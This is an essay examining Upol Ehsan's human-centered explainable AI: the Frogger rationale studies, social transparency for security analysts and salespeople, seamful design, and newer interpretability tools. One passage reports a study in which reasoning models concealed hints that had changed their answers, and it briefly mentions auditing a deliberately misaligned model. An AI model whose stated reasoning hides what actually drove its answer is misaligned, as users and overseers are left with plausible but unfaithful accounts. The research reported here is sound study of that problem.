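# Upol Ehsan on whose needs AI explanations should serve

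## What Ehsan argues and how the argument developed

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on how to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. The name dates back half a century to expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Interest revived around 2017, when businesses were adopting neural networks and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was funding work on how to explain them. A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can find a reason for the output by reading those numbers, so the system is a black box to the people who deal with it.

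Upol Ehsan, a computer scientist from Bangladesh who also holds a degree in philosophy, thinks the field has explained AI systems to too few people, mostly those who build them. His Khoury College faculty page, *Upol Ehsan*, lists a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology under Mark Riedl, an affiliation with the research institute Data & Society, and his current post as an assistant professor at Northeastern University. He criticises what he calls algorithm-centered XAI, the view that explaining an AI system means revealing how its model works. His alternative, human-centered XAI (HCXAI), starts from who needs the explanation and what that person must do with it.

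### Methods made for engineers

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) describe two main ways to make a model explainable. A developer can choose a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short decision tree, or keep an opaque model and add a separate procedure that explains its outputs afterwards. LIME is a well-known example of such a procedure. If a model refuses a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's decision on each, and fits a simple linear formula to those decisions. The formula's weights show which features counted most for this application and others close to it. A counterfactual method instead looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal, such as a higher income.

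A table of feature weights is a good tool for someone who knows what the features are and can change the model. Liao and Varshney note that researchers often developed explanation algorithms with no particular setting in mind, or mainly to help developers inspect their own models. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found that, in the organisations they studied, most deployments served machine learning engineers, who used the explanations to debug the model, rather than the end users affected by the model.

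Others had made this complaint before Ehsan. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that most AI researchers, themselves included, were designing explanations for themselves. They compared this to programmers designing products for themselves, which the software designer Alan Cooper had called "inmates running the asylum". They checked a reading list compiled by the field's own workshop and reported that, of its 17 research papers on the topic, four cited relevant work from the social sciences and only one built a model on it. They called this small sample merely illustrative. They proposed learning from psychology and philosophy how people explain things to one another. Ehsan adopted their complaint and proposed a broader remedy, which includes asking who holds power over the design.

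### The argument step by step

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) adopt a common definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The definition matters because why-questions are contrastive, as Miller and colleagues stress. A person who asks why something happened usually means why it happened rather than something else. "Because he was hot" can explain why Mr. Jones opened the window, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. One event can therefore have several correct explanations, and the questioner's interest determines which of them are useful.

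A good answer depends on who is asking and what that person has to do next. Ehsan returns to an example from *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020), in which the engineer of a self-driving car may need a different explanation from the rider. Ehsan and Riedl don't elaborate, but suppose the car brakes hard on what looks like an empty road. The engineer wants to know which sensor reading set off the braking in order to correct the fault, and a log of sensor values would show that. The log wouldn't help the rider, who wants to know whether something is really there and whether to take the wheel.

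Ehsan next claims that most existing methods answer the developer's question, while most of the consequences fall on other people, such as the applicant who is denied a loan or the patient whose scan waits too long. Ehsan concludes that researchers should design explanations for those people and test the explanations with them.

Ehsan's argument rests partly on three empirical claims. The first, that useful explanations vary with who is asking, has a good deal of psychology behind it. The second, that the methods favour developers, is supported by Bhatt and colleagues' finding, at least for 2019. The third, that outsiders bear the consequences, is clear enough in lending or medicine. These claims don't establish whose needs explanations should serve. For that, Ehsan needs a moral premise, roughly that people who must live with a decision have a claim to reasons they can use. He states this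 premise more often than he defends it. In the abstract of *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Ehsan (2024) wrote that systems which inform loan decisions "must be explainable to everyone, not just software engineers", and set the goal of a future in which anyone can deal with AI in a dignified manner.

Ehsan's argument can do without the moral premise in some cases. In their 2024 paper, Ehsan and Riedl warn that building explanations that make no difference to anybody is a costly mistake, which gives a company that sells software to doctors a commercial reason to find out what doctors need. A loan applicant is not the software company's customer, so the company has no such reason to find out what the applicant needs. In that case, the argument needs either the moral premise or a law. European law provides part of the reason. Liao and Varshney point out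 that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Other research also supports the demand for testing. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) had people choose between explanations that differed in format, length and level of detail, some for online advertisements and some for loan decisions. Counterfactual explanations, a favourite among researchers, were unpopular except after a bad outcome such as a refused loan, so researchers had at least partly misjudged their audience. However, the study measured what people liked, and people may like an explanation that does little for them.

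### The belief that opening the box is enough

Ehsan mainly argues against an idea he calls a "myth". In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, his essay for the online AI magazine The Gradient, he states it as "If you can just open the black box, everything else will be fine." He answers that not everything that matters is inside the box, because the people are outside it.

The 2024 paper applies the point to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A high-school student had asked Ehsan whether ChatGPT could help with homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he and Riedl had written. The summary was fluent, but the author names were invented. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, an error so plausible that Ehsan nearly missed it. Ehsan and Riedl conclude that nobody outside the company could look inside the model to see where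 it was reliable, and that looking would not have helped the student anyway, because a teenager with a deadline can't use the fact that something activates "neuron #2142". They propose judging an explanation by its actionability, meaning what a person can do with the information, such as change an input, contest a decision or learn when not to use the system.

The lesson about access holds only for models that their owners keep closed. The lesson about usefulness is stronger, but the authors themselves limit it by saying that raw weights mean nothing to most people *without* a summary or picture that translates them. A good translation of what goes on inside the model might serve the student very well. The argument therefore shows that opening the box is not enough, not that opening it is unnecessary. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) insist in *Position* that an explanation that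 claims to reflect a model has to be checked against that model. A smooth but false reason could have left the student trusting the invented authors even more.

Some causes lie outside the model. Ehsan and Riedl cite facial recognition software that misclassified women of color far too often because of whose faces were in its training data. Ehsan encountered another case as a consultant, when users ignored a security tool that was accurate and technically transparent.

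### What a field leaves out

Ehsan took a method for finding such blind spots from Philip Agre, an AI researcher who in 1997 proposed what he called a critical technical practice. Ehsan and Riedl summarise it in their 2020 paper as four steps: identify the core assumptions and metaphors of a field, notice what they push to the margin, bring that to the centre, and build technology that embodies it. Agre applied the method to the AI of his day, which treated intelligence as abstract reasoning, and brought the body and its surroundings back into it.

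Ehsan and Riedl apply the method to explainable AI and identify an assumption that explainability is a property of the model. They ask whether the "ability" in explainability lies in the model, in the person who interprets it, or somewhere between them. They then discuss trust, arguing that designers tend to build explanations that win the user's agreement and overlook reasonable doubt. For a system that flags fake news, an explanation that prompts some scepticism might serve the reader better than one that wins agreement.

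This method is useful for raising questions but not for deciding which matter most. Every research programme leaves something out, and an engineer could apply the same four steps to human-centered XAI and find that it treats the workings of the model as marginal. It takes a separate argument to show that a neglected topic should be central.

Ehsan also favours participatory design, because designers who cannot see their own assumptions need to work with people who can. Participatory design gives users a say at every stage and, as Ehsan and Riedl describe it, challenges the balance of power between designer and user. They pair it with value-sensitive design, in which researchers use exercises such as a deck of "Envisioning Cards" to draw out what the people involved care about and where they disagree. With value-sensitive design alone, a designer can carefully record everybody's values and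 still make every decision alone, which participatory design is meant to prevent. Both methods are slow, and Ehsan and Riedl admit that the work depends on the partner community's timetable, needs consent at several levels of an organisation and can delay publication.

### From the user to the affected person

The "human" in human-centered XAI can belong to any of three groups, which should be kept apart. Developers build and repair the model. End users, such as doctors or security analysts, work with its output. Affected people have their lives changed by the output, whether or not they ever see the system. Liao and Varshney add administrators and regulators, and they say the groups need explanations for different purposes. An end user has to decide how far to rely on the system, while an affected person wants to contest the result or learn how to change it. Ehsan shifts between end users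 and affected people, often without saying so. His 2020 paper is mostly about non-technical end users, while the loan applicant in his 2024 talk is an affected person who may never touch the software. His favourite example, the rider in a self-driving car, obscures the difference because the rider is both.

Ehsan describes the development of his idea as three "turns". In the turn to the machine, around 2017 and 2018, he and his colleagues got a game-playing AI to give reasons for its moves in plain English, a technique they named rationale generation. In the turn to the human, in 2019, they studied whether people found those reasons any good. The turn to the sociotechnical, meaning technology together with the people and organisations around it, produced the 2020 paper and, a year later, a proposal to show users what their colleagues had done with the AI's earlier advice. His work then extended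 to people with no say in the system at all, in a project on how the algorithmic grading of British-run exams in 2020 affected students in Bangladesh. That project is part of his work on the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries that often use systems designed elsewhere. His thinking did not develop strictly in this order. In a November 2021 interview with The Gradient, *Upol Ehsan Interview*, he said that he had studied how technology behaves in the Global South before he had heard of explainable AI, and that the security project had shaped his thinking before he coined the term "human-centered XAI".

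Ehsan has also built a community around the idea. In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, he, Mara and colleagues proposed the first HCXAI workshop, planned for about thirty participants at the 2021 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They credited the "inmates" critique and particularly invited people from the Global South. Ehsan says more than a hundred people came. The workshop has run every year since. In *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, a profile for Northeastern, Posner puts total attendance at over 400. The 2026 workshop covered AI agents.

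The rest of the field has changed its stated views more than its practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues, writing for one of the largest machine learning conferences, endorse the human-centered critics and cite Ehsan among them. They also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from the three leading conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a study with users. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% of whom said that explaining results to end users was difficult. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a far lower figure of 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. However, they searched only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they missed user studies that weren't mentioned there. The 11% figure is probably more accurate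 for machine learning, but it excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

### Developers' needs, and needs that conflict

Developers need explanations too, and the people whom a system affects are often better off when developers get them. An engineer who discovers that a lending model penalises a postcode can fix the fault for every future applicant, whereas an explanation given to one applicant will not. Ehsan accepts this. In the 2020 paper, he and Riedl write that model-centered work "rightfully" gets much of the field's attention, and he told The Gradient that algorithm-centered work is not bad, only that the person who opens the box needs "just as much attention". His complaint is about proportion, which makes his position milder than the talk of a myth suggests, and the survey figures support it. When an engineer finds a fault that the employer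 doesn't want to fix, though, the applicant does need an explanation of their own.

It is less clear whose needs should take priority when they conflict. Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a large American hospital where teams of radiologists work through a list of cases ordered by an AI system. A bad ordering can delay a report or mean that nobody looks at an emergency trauma patient in time. Ehsan and Riedl ask, but don't answer, whether the explanations should encourage radiologists to accept the order or to question it, and what tensions exist between the values of the administration, the insurance industry and the radiologists.

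Suppose the radiologists want explanations detailed enough to let them overrule the list, the administrators want them short enough to keep the queue moving, and the insurers want a record of why one case went ahead of another. No single design will satisfy all three, because stopping to question the list takes time. Participatory design would bring the groups together, and the Envisioning Cards would make their disagreement explicit. Someone would still have to resolve it, and without a rule for doing so, whoever pays for the software would probably decide.

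Ehsan replies that he never set out to supply a rule. In his essay for The Gradient he calls his approach an "ethos of design" and denies that it is prescriptive. That is reasonable for a design method, but it doesn't suit a claim about whom explanations *ought* to serve. His argument could also yield a rule. If bearing the consequences gives a person a claim, then whoever has the most at stake comes first. In the hospital that is the patient, who is missing from the three groups that Ehsan and Riedl list. But a trauma patient can't use an explanation of the queue. A radiologist who can see why the case is ninth can protect the patient by moving it up, so a designer who puts the patient first will write the explanation for the radiologist and accept that it slows the queue.

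## The game-playing AI and readers without AI training

Ehsan's first explanations for people who are not engineers came from a project on the arcade game Frogger, in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then over a river by jumping from log to log. People learn the game quickly, but the program that Ehsan and his colleagues trained to play it chose its moves in a way human players wouldn't recognise. It used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each possible move in each situation will eventually bring. These estimates are numbers called Q-values, and the program makes the move with the highest one.

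An accurate explanation of a move would be that it "had the highest Q value given this state", an example from *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017). That is true of every move the trained program makes, so it doesn't help a newcomer understand any one of them. The team proposed giving the reason a person would have given for the same move. They called the technique rationalization and later renamed it rationale generation, partly because the older word can suggest making excuses (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019, *Automated Rationale Generation*).

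### Turning moves into sentences

In the first version, twelve people from three continents played Frogger and said aloud why they made their moves. They then matched their transcribed remarks to the moves, which gave the team 225 moves paired with reasons. Training a neural network takes far more examples, so the team wrote a set of rules, called a grammar, that could produce similar sentences for any situation in the game. They trained the network on those sentences.

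They used an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation at the time. The encoder takes in symbols representing the board before the move, the move, and the board afterwards, and condenses them into a list of numbers. The decoder turns that list into an English sentence, one word at a time. The input does not include the Q-values, which determined the move.

On three test maps, the network produced the right kind of sentence for the situation between 69% and 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common kind would have scored about 20% at best. A sentence counted as right if it was the kind that the grammar, which was based on the twelve players, would have produced. The test couldn't show whether a sentence gave the program's actual reason for moving.

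Fifty-three adults then watched a version of the game presented as a space rescue, in which robots fetched food that the viewers supposedly needed to survive. Three robots took the same route. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. The viewers found the robot with rationales the most satisfying. One wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it "talks too much".

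For the second version, in 2019, the team dropped the grammar and collected explanations of over 2,000 moves from 60 people. The game paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Speech recognition software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. The team trained the network on these sentences without cleaning them up, and one of the resulting rationales refers to a floating log as a "law", presumably because the software had misheard a player.

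The team also produced rationales in two styles. For the short style, the network received only a seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog, which is all the game-playing program needed to play well, and for the detailed style it received the whole board. When the frog stepped to the right, the short rationale was that there were cars to the left and in front, so it had to move right to avoid them. The detailed rationale for the same step was that it moved right "to be more centered", which left more time to react to a car from either side.

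### What the viewers preferred

The team showed 128 people five moves each, with three rationales for every move. One rationale came from the network, and the other two were players' remarks, one that three researchers had agreed was the best and one picked at random. The viewers rated how much confidence each rationale gave them in the frog, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move and how much it helped them understand. Both of the network's styles beat the random remarks on all four ratings, and the best human remarks beat both styles. The team acknowledges that the random remarks are easy to beat, since most of them describe some other situation. Viewers also disagreed about what made a rationale seem human, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

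Another 65 people compared the two styles directly. They preferred the detailed one by 48 to 15 for the confidence it gave them, by 46 to 17 for a companion robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected.

All of these are opinions about sentences. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020), a later study of the technique, notes that the Frogger work mainly measured whether people felt they understood, and instead measures how well people perform a task. Nobody in the Frogger studies had to predict the frog's next move or decide when to take over, as a person working with a real robot might. In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues also had the network supply reasons for moves made by human players, not by the program, so a high rating means that a reason suits a person's move.

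### Readers with and without AI training

Ehsan next asked whether people who have studied AI read explanations differently from people who haven't. In *The Who in XAI*, which first circulated in 2021, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) used the space rescue again with two groups. One was 96 students on an undergraduate AI course, and the other was 83 people from an online marketplace for small jobs who all reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education.

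The participants watched the same three kinds of robot. The third robot's numbers were its Q-values, but the team removed the labels, so participants couldn't tell directly what the numbers measured or which move each one belonged to. They then ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing the participant would be to give each one a second chance after a failure.

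Both groups ranked the robot that gave rationales first overall and didn't differ significantly in how they ranked it, but they did differ on the other two robots. The students preferred rationales to plain announcements on all five rankings, whereas the untrained group clearly preferred them only for friendliness. That is a modest advantage for a technique meant to serve non-experts, since the announcing robot gave no reasons. Some untrained participants valued the announcements as confirmation that, as one put it, "nothing crazy is going on".

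The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet ranked the robot that displayed the numbers as more intelligent. The untrained group ranked the numbers below the announcements on everything except intelligence, where the group had no clear favourite. All three robots ran the same program and made the same moves, so the numbers could not have been a sign of greater intelligence.

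The students' comments suggest that they took mathematics as evidence of a working method. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, though few could say what the numbers meant. One thought this robot would be the most useful to debug "if I were to understand what that numbers mean". Q-values show which move the program ranks highest but not why. Some untrained participants trusted the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

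This is evidence, though not proof, against the idea that people with technical training can safely use technical output. The participants were students, and working engineers normally know what their numbers stand for. A few students worked out that the robot always took the action with the highest number, which an engineer could use to find where a program goes wrong. However, Ehsan and colleagues cite evidence that data scientists trust SHAP too much. SHAP, like LIME, gives each feature a numerical weight. Labels and experience may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

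Ehsan and colleagues call such an effect an explainability pitfall, meaning a harm that results from adding an explanation even though nobody meant to mislead. A dark pattern, by contrast, is an interface designed to trick people. Their example is the numbers, which the team had included for comparison and expected to explain nothing, yet participants found reasons in them to trust the robot. A company that displays accurate figures from its model in good faith could mislead its customers in the same way. Because the figures are accurate, the company would discover the problem only by testing the display on the people who will read it.

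### How much a reader's background matters

*The Who in XAI* compared two existing groups, so, as its authors acknowledge, some other difference between students and online workers, such as how often they use AI, may account for part of the result. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of background in a more realistic task and found few. They gave 149 people twenty minutes to check online comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or not, with LIME highlighting the words that most influenced each classification. The participants then answered twelve questions about how the system worked.

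Neither gender nor previous experience with AI made a detectable difference to the scores. Older people scored slightly lower, by about two points out of 15 for a thirty-year difference in age. People who rated high on openness to new ideas also scored slightly lower, although the researchers doubt that their short questionnaire measured openness well. They warn that tailoring explanations to individual traits may be a "rabbit hole".

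Their result challenges Ehsan less than it first appears to, because the study mostly compared lay people with other lay people. Participants rated their own AI experience at about 3 out of 10 on average, and none rated it above 6. Nimmo and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on larger differences, such as those between data scientists, specialists in other fields and regulators. So designers have some reason to write separate explanations for broad groups, but little reason to write them for personality types.

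They also found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they answered the questions. This is a bigger problem for Ehsan's early work because the Frogger viewers reported only what they felt they understood, so their ratings are weak evidence of actual understanding.

Newer research has the same weakness. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people technical charts about AI predictions, with and without a plain-language commentary by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the commentary raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which fits Ehsan's claim that background matters. But trust rose more among people who often used AI in general, so "AI background" may be too crude a category.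 Both findings come from exploratory analyses.

Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone had read the charts correctly. At least one commentary also stated that the charts had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That sentence could increase a reader's trust even if they understood nothing else on the page.

### Pleasing reasons and true ones

A rationale can please a lay reader without being faithful, that is, without reporting what produced the output. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rationales need not be "truly representative of the algorithm's decision-making process". In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl wrote that the method gives up an accurate view of how the agent decides in return for an immediate response. They also expected the detailed style of rationale to use information that the game-playing program ignores. Viewers preferred that style by about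 three to one, and it gave them more confidence, even though it was less connected to how the program plays.

Ehsan defends the method by analogy with people, who often don't know what caused their own decisions and give a plausible reason when asked. Others accept such reasons and learn something from them. But once a person has given a reason, we can hold them to it, and many people will try to act consistently with it. The Frogger rationales don't work this way, because the network that generates them has no influence on the program that chooses the moves.

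If a faulty Q-value sends the frog under a truck, the network will probably still give a sensible reason for the move, because it learned from people who mostly had sensible reasons for theirs. The viewer then won't notice the fault. Yet the 2017 paper lists diagnosing such failures among the uses of an explanation, since an operator who knows why a robot failed can retrain it or report a bug. Ehsan and colleagues suggest adding a more accurate explanation where one is necessary, but readers can't tell from a fluent sentence when they need one.

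Language models can have this problem too, even though the same network produces both the answer and the reasons for it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave multiple-choice questions to two early-2025 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and slipped in hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A user who read the reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument and no sign of the hint.

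Ehsan comes closest to a reply when he calls for explanations that sometimes provoke doubt, although he doesn't present this as an answer about faithfulness. In *The Who in XAI*, he and his colleagues suggest ways to do this. A prompt or a short delay could interrupt a hasty judgement. Training could show people cases in which impressive numbers are gibberish. A rationale could also expand to show the Q-values behind the move, so that readers can compare the two. Ehsan and his colleagues recognise that people become less satisfied when they constantly have to stop and think, and they don't want to eliminate quick judgements.

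Only the unfolding rationale gives readers something true to check the sentence against, and it would mainly help those who know what a Q-value is. The other measures may make readers more careful, but people who are suspicious in general doubt good reasons as much as bad ones.

In a better example from Ehsan and colleagues, a loan officer learns that the developers trained a lending system on North American data, although the bank uses it in South Asia. When the system rejects a wealthy farmer whose sources of income are unlike those in the data, the officer has a specific reason to overrule it. This information helps because it is true. An invented reason for the rejection, however natural it sounded, would have made the officer less likely to overrule the system.

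## The security tool whose users ignored its explanations

A technology company hired Ehsan to find out why its security analysts ignored an AI system that gave accurate advice. The system helped them manage a firewall, which controls the traffic entering and leaving a computer network. Traffic passes through numbered openings called ports. Staff open ports and forget to close them, which over time gives attackers more ways in. The AI explained its recommendations in technical terms, but according to Ehsan's essay for The Gradient, hardly anyone used the tool. The team's director thought the explanations needed better wording, so the company had turned to Ehsan, a specialist in rationale generation.

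Ehsan interviewed and surveyed the people involved and observed them at work. He concluded that the trouble was who would take the blame. An analyst who followed bad advice would suffer for it, while the AI "would not get fired if it was wrong". The analysts thought this was unfair, and they had no legitimate way to contest a recommendation, so they didn't use the tool. Wording the explanations better would have solved neither problem. An analyst may understand perfectly why the AI recommends closing a port and still not know who will be held responsible if that cuts off a customer.

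The analysts wanted to see what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations. Ehsan's team added a record of those actions, and he writes that engagement "shot through the roof". He attributes the increase to "distributed accountability", since analysts no longer made each decision alone.

The evidence for the remedy is weak. Ehsan doesn't name the company or give any figures, and the only account is his own. He had also held design sessions with the people involved, who may have taken more interest in the tool because they had helped to change it. He doesn't report whether the analysts then closed the right ports. One case is enough to show that a sound explanation can fail for reasons outside the model, but not enough to judge the remedy.

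### Who did what, when and why

Ehsan calls the remedy social transparency. It means adding four pieces of information to an AI's recommendation: who received similar advice before, what they did with it and how that turned out, when they did it, and why. *Expanding Explainability*, a 2021 CHI paper by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, explored the idea with people who use or build AI systems at work. In four workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies identified the four kinds of information. The researchers then interviewed 29 people from six companies. Eleven of them worked in cybersecurity, and most of the others in sales or healthcare.

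Each interviewee played a salesperson who had to quote a client a price for software. An AI tool recommended $100 and listed the factors behind that figure, such as the cost of the product and the sales targets. The interviewee named a price and rated their confidence in it out of ten. The interviewer then revealed that most colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, and showed the records of three of them. One of these colleagues was a director who had sold at a loss to keep a customer during the pandemic.

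After reading the records, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Some said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more. When asked which information mattered most, interviewees gave almost equal weight to what colleagues had done and why, and much less to who had done it and when.

The client was imaginary, so nobody can say whether $73.80 was a better price. The interviewees' prices also moved much closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Either learning about the market from the records or copying the director would have had this effect. One interviewee said the director's discount "gives [them] the permission to do the same". Ehsan and colleagues call their results formative, meaning that the results can guide a design but don't evaluate it.

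The interviewees raised the risk that people would follow the crowd or a senior colleague, and one thought this especially serious in hiring. Others worried about privacy. Most salespeople were happy to show names and photographs, but many people from healthcare and government services were not. Some suggested showing only a person's position, which would protect the person but make it harder to ask them for more context. A long record would also take time to write and read. One designer doubted that busy oncologists would explain their decisions for other people's benefit, since "they're giving you work for free".

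### From explanation to accountability

Across these works, Ehsan connects explanation to accountability in steps. An explanation should let people take informed action, which includes contesting the AI when it is wrong. A record of who accepted or rejected the AI's advice, and why, then makes it possible to hold people accountable. Each step depends on something an explanation can't supply.

People can act on an explanation only if they have the authority to do so. Most interviewees used AI because their employers required it, and rejecting its advice often meant time-consuming reports and a manual review. One said that a person "can't just say no to the AI". A colleague's reasons might help such a person complete the report but wouldn't shorten it.

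Ehsan usually uses "contestability" to mean that users have what they need to justify rejecting an output, but they also need a way to get it changed. A salesperson can charge less than the AI recommends. A security analyst who rejects a bad recommendation may protect the network that day, but the system could give the next analyst the same advice. Some data scientists in the study wanted to feed colleagues' comments back into the model, which might correct such errors, but the researchers didn't test this. A colleague's refusal is also only as good as the reason behind it, so an analyst who rejects advice just because someone else did has protection from blame but no justification for the decision.

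The step to accountability is the weakest part of the argument. One security analyst said that even a single colleague's example would help because "It distributes the risk." But accountability requires someone to answer for an outcome and face consequences if it is wrong. If a dozen analysts accept the same bad recommendation, each can say the other eleven did the same, so all of them are safer than they would have been alone. The developer is no worse off than before. The record lists the analysts who used the system but leaves out the engineers who built it and the manager who bought it. In the firewall case, social transparency may have helped the analysts tolerate an unfair arrangement without making it fair.

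The record could affect the developer too. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that engineers could study it to find out why a system fails, and that regulators could use it to judge how well the system performs. If most of a sales team rejects a tool's prices and explains why, their employer has good evidence for a complaint to the supplier. But the supplier will face consequences only if its contract with the employer provides for them or a regulator has the power to impose them. The record would be better evidence if it also covered the developer's side, such as which version of the model gave the advice, who received the complaint and what they changed.

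The record could make the analysts' position worse. The analyst who welcomed the shared risk also valued the record for investigations after an attack, but warned of a "dark side" in organisations that like to watch their staff. A manager looking for someone to blame could use its list of names and decisions. Ehsan doesn't say who could read the record at the firewall company, although the analysts' safety depended on it.

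### When nobody outside can open the model

In their 2024 paper, Ehsan and Riedl extend the lesson of the firewall to large language models. Outsiders can't inspect the best-known of these models, but social transparency doesn't require access to them. An employer can attach colleagues' experience to any recommendation, even when the system that produced it is opaque.

It does require colleagues who receive similar advice. Security analysts and salespeople have them, but the student who wanted ChatGPT's help with homework was asking about one particular text, and probably nobody he knew had asked the same question. Ehsan and Riedl have another suggestion that suits him better. A separate system could break his question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check, and ask the model those. If he wanted a summary of a paper, the system could ask who wrote it or how many parts its framework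 had, and he could check the answers against the first page. They report that such questions have helped people judge when to trust an answer. The method can show the student that an answer is unreliable but not why the model produced it, so it is closer to a test than to an explanation.

Their remaining suggestion is to show people where a system tends to fail. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) takes the idea from designers who object to technology that hides all its seams. The standard example is a map of a building's Wi-Fi that marks where the signal is weak, so people can sit elsewhere. In an AI system, a seam is a mismatch between what the developers assumed and the conditions in which people use it.

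Their main example is a bank whose lending software rejects Ahmed, one of its best customers. The loan officer, Nadia, checks the list of features behind the decision and finds nothing odd. The developers last updated the software in 2020, when an applicant could have at most three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew the software was out of date, she could send the application for manual review. The list may describe the software's reasoning accurately and still not help her, because the error is in a rule that used to be correct.

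To find seams before they do harm, a team first imagines what could go wrong. It then asks what its own members could do to *make* that happen, a technique borrowed from safety engineering, and looks for such causes at each stage from data collection to maintenance. Finally, it chooses to show users the seams that help them act on the AI's advice, reject it, or adapt it to a purpose the designers hadn't planned.

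Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, mostly AI practitioners, in sessions of about an hour. They report that it helped participants foresee harms and trace their causes. The participants worked on an invented scenario, though six loan officers had helped write it, so the study can't show whether teams would anticipate the failures that later occur, or whether officers who see the seams make better decisions.

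Choosing what to hide is a bigger difficulty. If a team finds too many useful seams, Ehsan and colleagues let it rank them partly by how well they fit the company's business goals. A lender could then leave out the seams that would lead to costly reviews. Ehsan and colleagues also say that the "user" in their scenario is Nadia, the loan officer, and not Ahmed, the applicant. Nadia would learn about the outdated limit, and Ahmed would depend on her to act on it.

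### What researchers can now read inside a model

Ehsan and Riedl doubted in 2024 that looking inside a large language model would give ordinary people anything they could use. Researchers have since made a model's internal computations much easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations into English. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes between reading a text and writing a reply. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that training starts with two copies of the model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about what the model computed. The Frogger rationales had no such connection to the program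 that made the moves.

But *From Correlation to Cause* also notes that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was given, and that further training doesn't reduce how often this happens. A researcher can catch these errors by looking at the text. Claims about what the model was planning are harder to check, and a lay reader would have little reason to doubt them.

So far the main beneficiaries are people who examine models for a living. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with the method were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The code and trained versions for popular open models are public, so researchers outside Anthropic can also use the method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that understanding of models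 still lags behind what they can do. They list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to give non-experts direct access to a model's computation. They work at Northeastern, as Ehsan does, and they borrow his idea of a seam to describe the gap between a chatbot's finished reply and the computation behind it. Their website shows which words the model's intermediate state is closest to at each layer. Users can also change that state and see how the answer changes. For example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but if the user drags in the right cell from a run of the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer becomes "Paris". The user has then found a place in the model that holds information the answer depends on.

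Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with an established teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, in a trial with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. The PatchLens group answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly and the Transformer Explainer group 8.7, but the difference was too uncertain to show which tool taught more. PatchLens got more people to experiment, with 21 of its 32 users writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also found their tool less mentally demanding.

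These results weaken the claim that ordinary people can't look inside a language model, but they don't yet show that looking inside one helps people make decisions. The questions tested general knowledge about how language models work, and nobody had to judge whether to rely on a particular answer. The technique works best when the next word is easy to predict, which is rarely true of a homework summary. It also needs a model whose weights are public, so it wouldn't work on ChatGPT, which the student was using.

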